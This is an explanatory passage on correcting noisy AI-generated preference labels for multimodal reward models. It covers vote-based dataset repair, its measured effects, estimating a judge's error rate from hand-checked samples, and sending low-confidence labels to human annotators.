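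In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked on the labels themselves to train a multimodal reward model. They built new pairs by drawing several answers to each question from one randomly chosen model, which keeps the style similar. GPT-5.2 then scored the answers twice, once side by side and once separately. The researchers kept a pair only if both scorings preferred the same answer, which removes labels that depend on the order of the answers. GPT-5.2 also had a reference answer, so it did not have to rely only on its own reading of the image.

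They then repaired five public datasets, including RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and MM-RLHF:

1. Several reward models vote on each pair. Where the vote contradicts the label, the researchers reverse the half of the labels with the strongest votes against them.
2. Their own reward model checks every pair and keeps those where it agrees with the label.
3. Several multimodal models compare the remaining pairs, in both orders, and the majority decides. Ties go.
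4. The reward model trains on the repaired data, and the cycle repeats.

The table gives the share of human preferences that the reward model matched on two of the benchmarks, and across all three benchmarks combined.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| New pairs and unrepaired public data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
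| New pairs and repaired public data | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

Adding the public data without repairs doubled the number of pairs but made the reward model 3.9 points worse. After repairs, adding the data improved the model by 1.1 points. The repaired set is only 13,000 pairs smaller, so most of the benefit must have come from changing labels rather than deleting pairs. On the third benchmark, which comes from the MM-RLHF project, the unrepaired data did better (92.9% against 89.4%), but the difference is six pairs out of 170.

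There is less evidence on hallucination. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used their reward model to label pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. After DPO, its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.93 to 3.18, compared with 3.11 and 3.04 for two rival reward models. They did not repeat this with a reward model trained on the unrepaired data, so the effect of the repairs on hallucination is unknown. Voting also cannot remove errors that all the voters share. If most of the reward models score detailed answers higher, the vote could reverse correct labels that favour plainer ones.

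### Checking a sample by hand

People can estimate a judge's flip rate by checking a random sample of its labels. If they check 400 pairs and find 40 wrong, the estimate is 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points. Checking 400 pairs would cost $120 at the 30 cents per comparison that Sun and colleagues paid.

The checkers make mistakes too. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the checkers independently misjudge 10% of pairs, they will dispute 18% of the labels. Having two people check the same pairs gives an estimate of the checkers' error rate, f. The share of labels that are wrong is then (disputed share − f)/(1 − 2f), which here is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 10%. Checkers also need to be able to call a pair a tie, because counting ties as agreement makes a judge look better than it is.

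In the hedging example, the careless judge and the biased judge are both wrong 20% of the time, so a single flip rate would not reveal the bias. If the 400 checked pairs were split by which response hedges, the biased judge would have no errors in one half and an error rate of about 40% in the other, give or take 7 points. The same check works for length or any other feature someone thinks to test.

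Rare errors are harder to find. In the earlier sink example, the judge was wrong on 160 of 200 sink pairs in a set of 10,000. A random sample of 400 would contain about eight sink pairs, six of them with wrong labels, and these could easily go unnoticed among the other errors. It would be better to check 50 pairs for each commonly invented object, choosing pairs that differ over that object.

Human checks also fail when people share the judge's bias, for instance if both overrate confident detail. *JABER* (2026) addresses this problem for data labelling in general. It starts from an existing label and chooses the next check to minimise expected loss, allowing for a persistent bias that human and AI annotators share. Agreement between annotators who share a bias is weaker evidence than it seems.

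### Sending only the uncertain pairs to people

People could also relabel only the pairs that the judge labels with low confidence. Suppose a judge labels 8,000 pairs with high confidence and gets 5% of them wrong, and labels another 2,000 with low confidence and gets 35% of them wrong. Its overall flip rate is 11%. If people who err 5% of the time relabel the low-confidence pairs, the flip rate falls to 5%. This costs $600, compared with $3,000 for having people label all 10,000 pairs. Relabelling 2,000 random pairs would lower the flip rate only to 9.8%.

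*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) adds an error guarantee to this idea for labelling tasks in general. Its method uses a set of expert labels to choose an uncertainty threshold and sends items above that threshold to experts, which keeps the overall error below a chosen limit with high probability. When several AI models or non-expert annotators are available, the method can also learn which to trust for each item.

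*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human and AI labels differently to train text-only reward models. People verified a set of preference pairs, and language models labelled further pairs after seeing the human labels for similar ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested choosing uncertain pairs for labelling during DPO on language models, and found that choosing at random was hard to beat. Unlike in the example above, an automatic judge supplied all the labels, and the pairs not chosen were left out of training, whereas in the example they would keep their AI labels.

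Adding human corrections to AI-labelled pairs helped in one of the multimodal experiments described earlier, but replacing half of the AI-labelled pairs with human-labelled ones did not help in another. Neither experiment used the judge's uncertainty to choose which pairs people labelled.

Routing catches a wrong label only if the judge's confidence in it is low. A judge that associates kitchens with sinks may accept an invented sink with high confidence, and that pair would never reach a person. Using some of the human labels on randomly chosen high-confidence pairs could catch some of these errors. In the example above, 400 of the 2,000 human labels would be enough to estimate the 5% error rate among high-confidence pairs to within about 2 percentage points.
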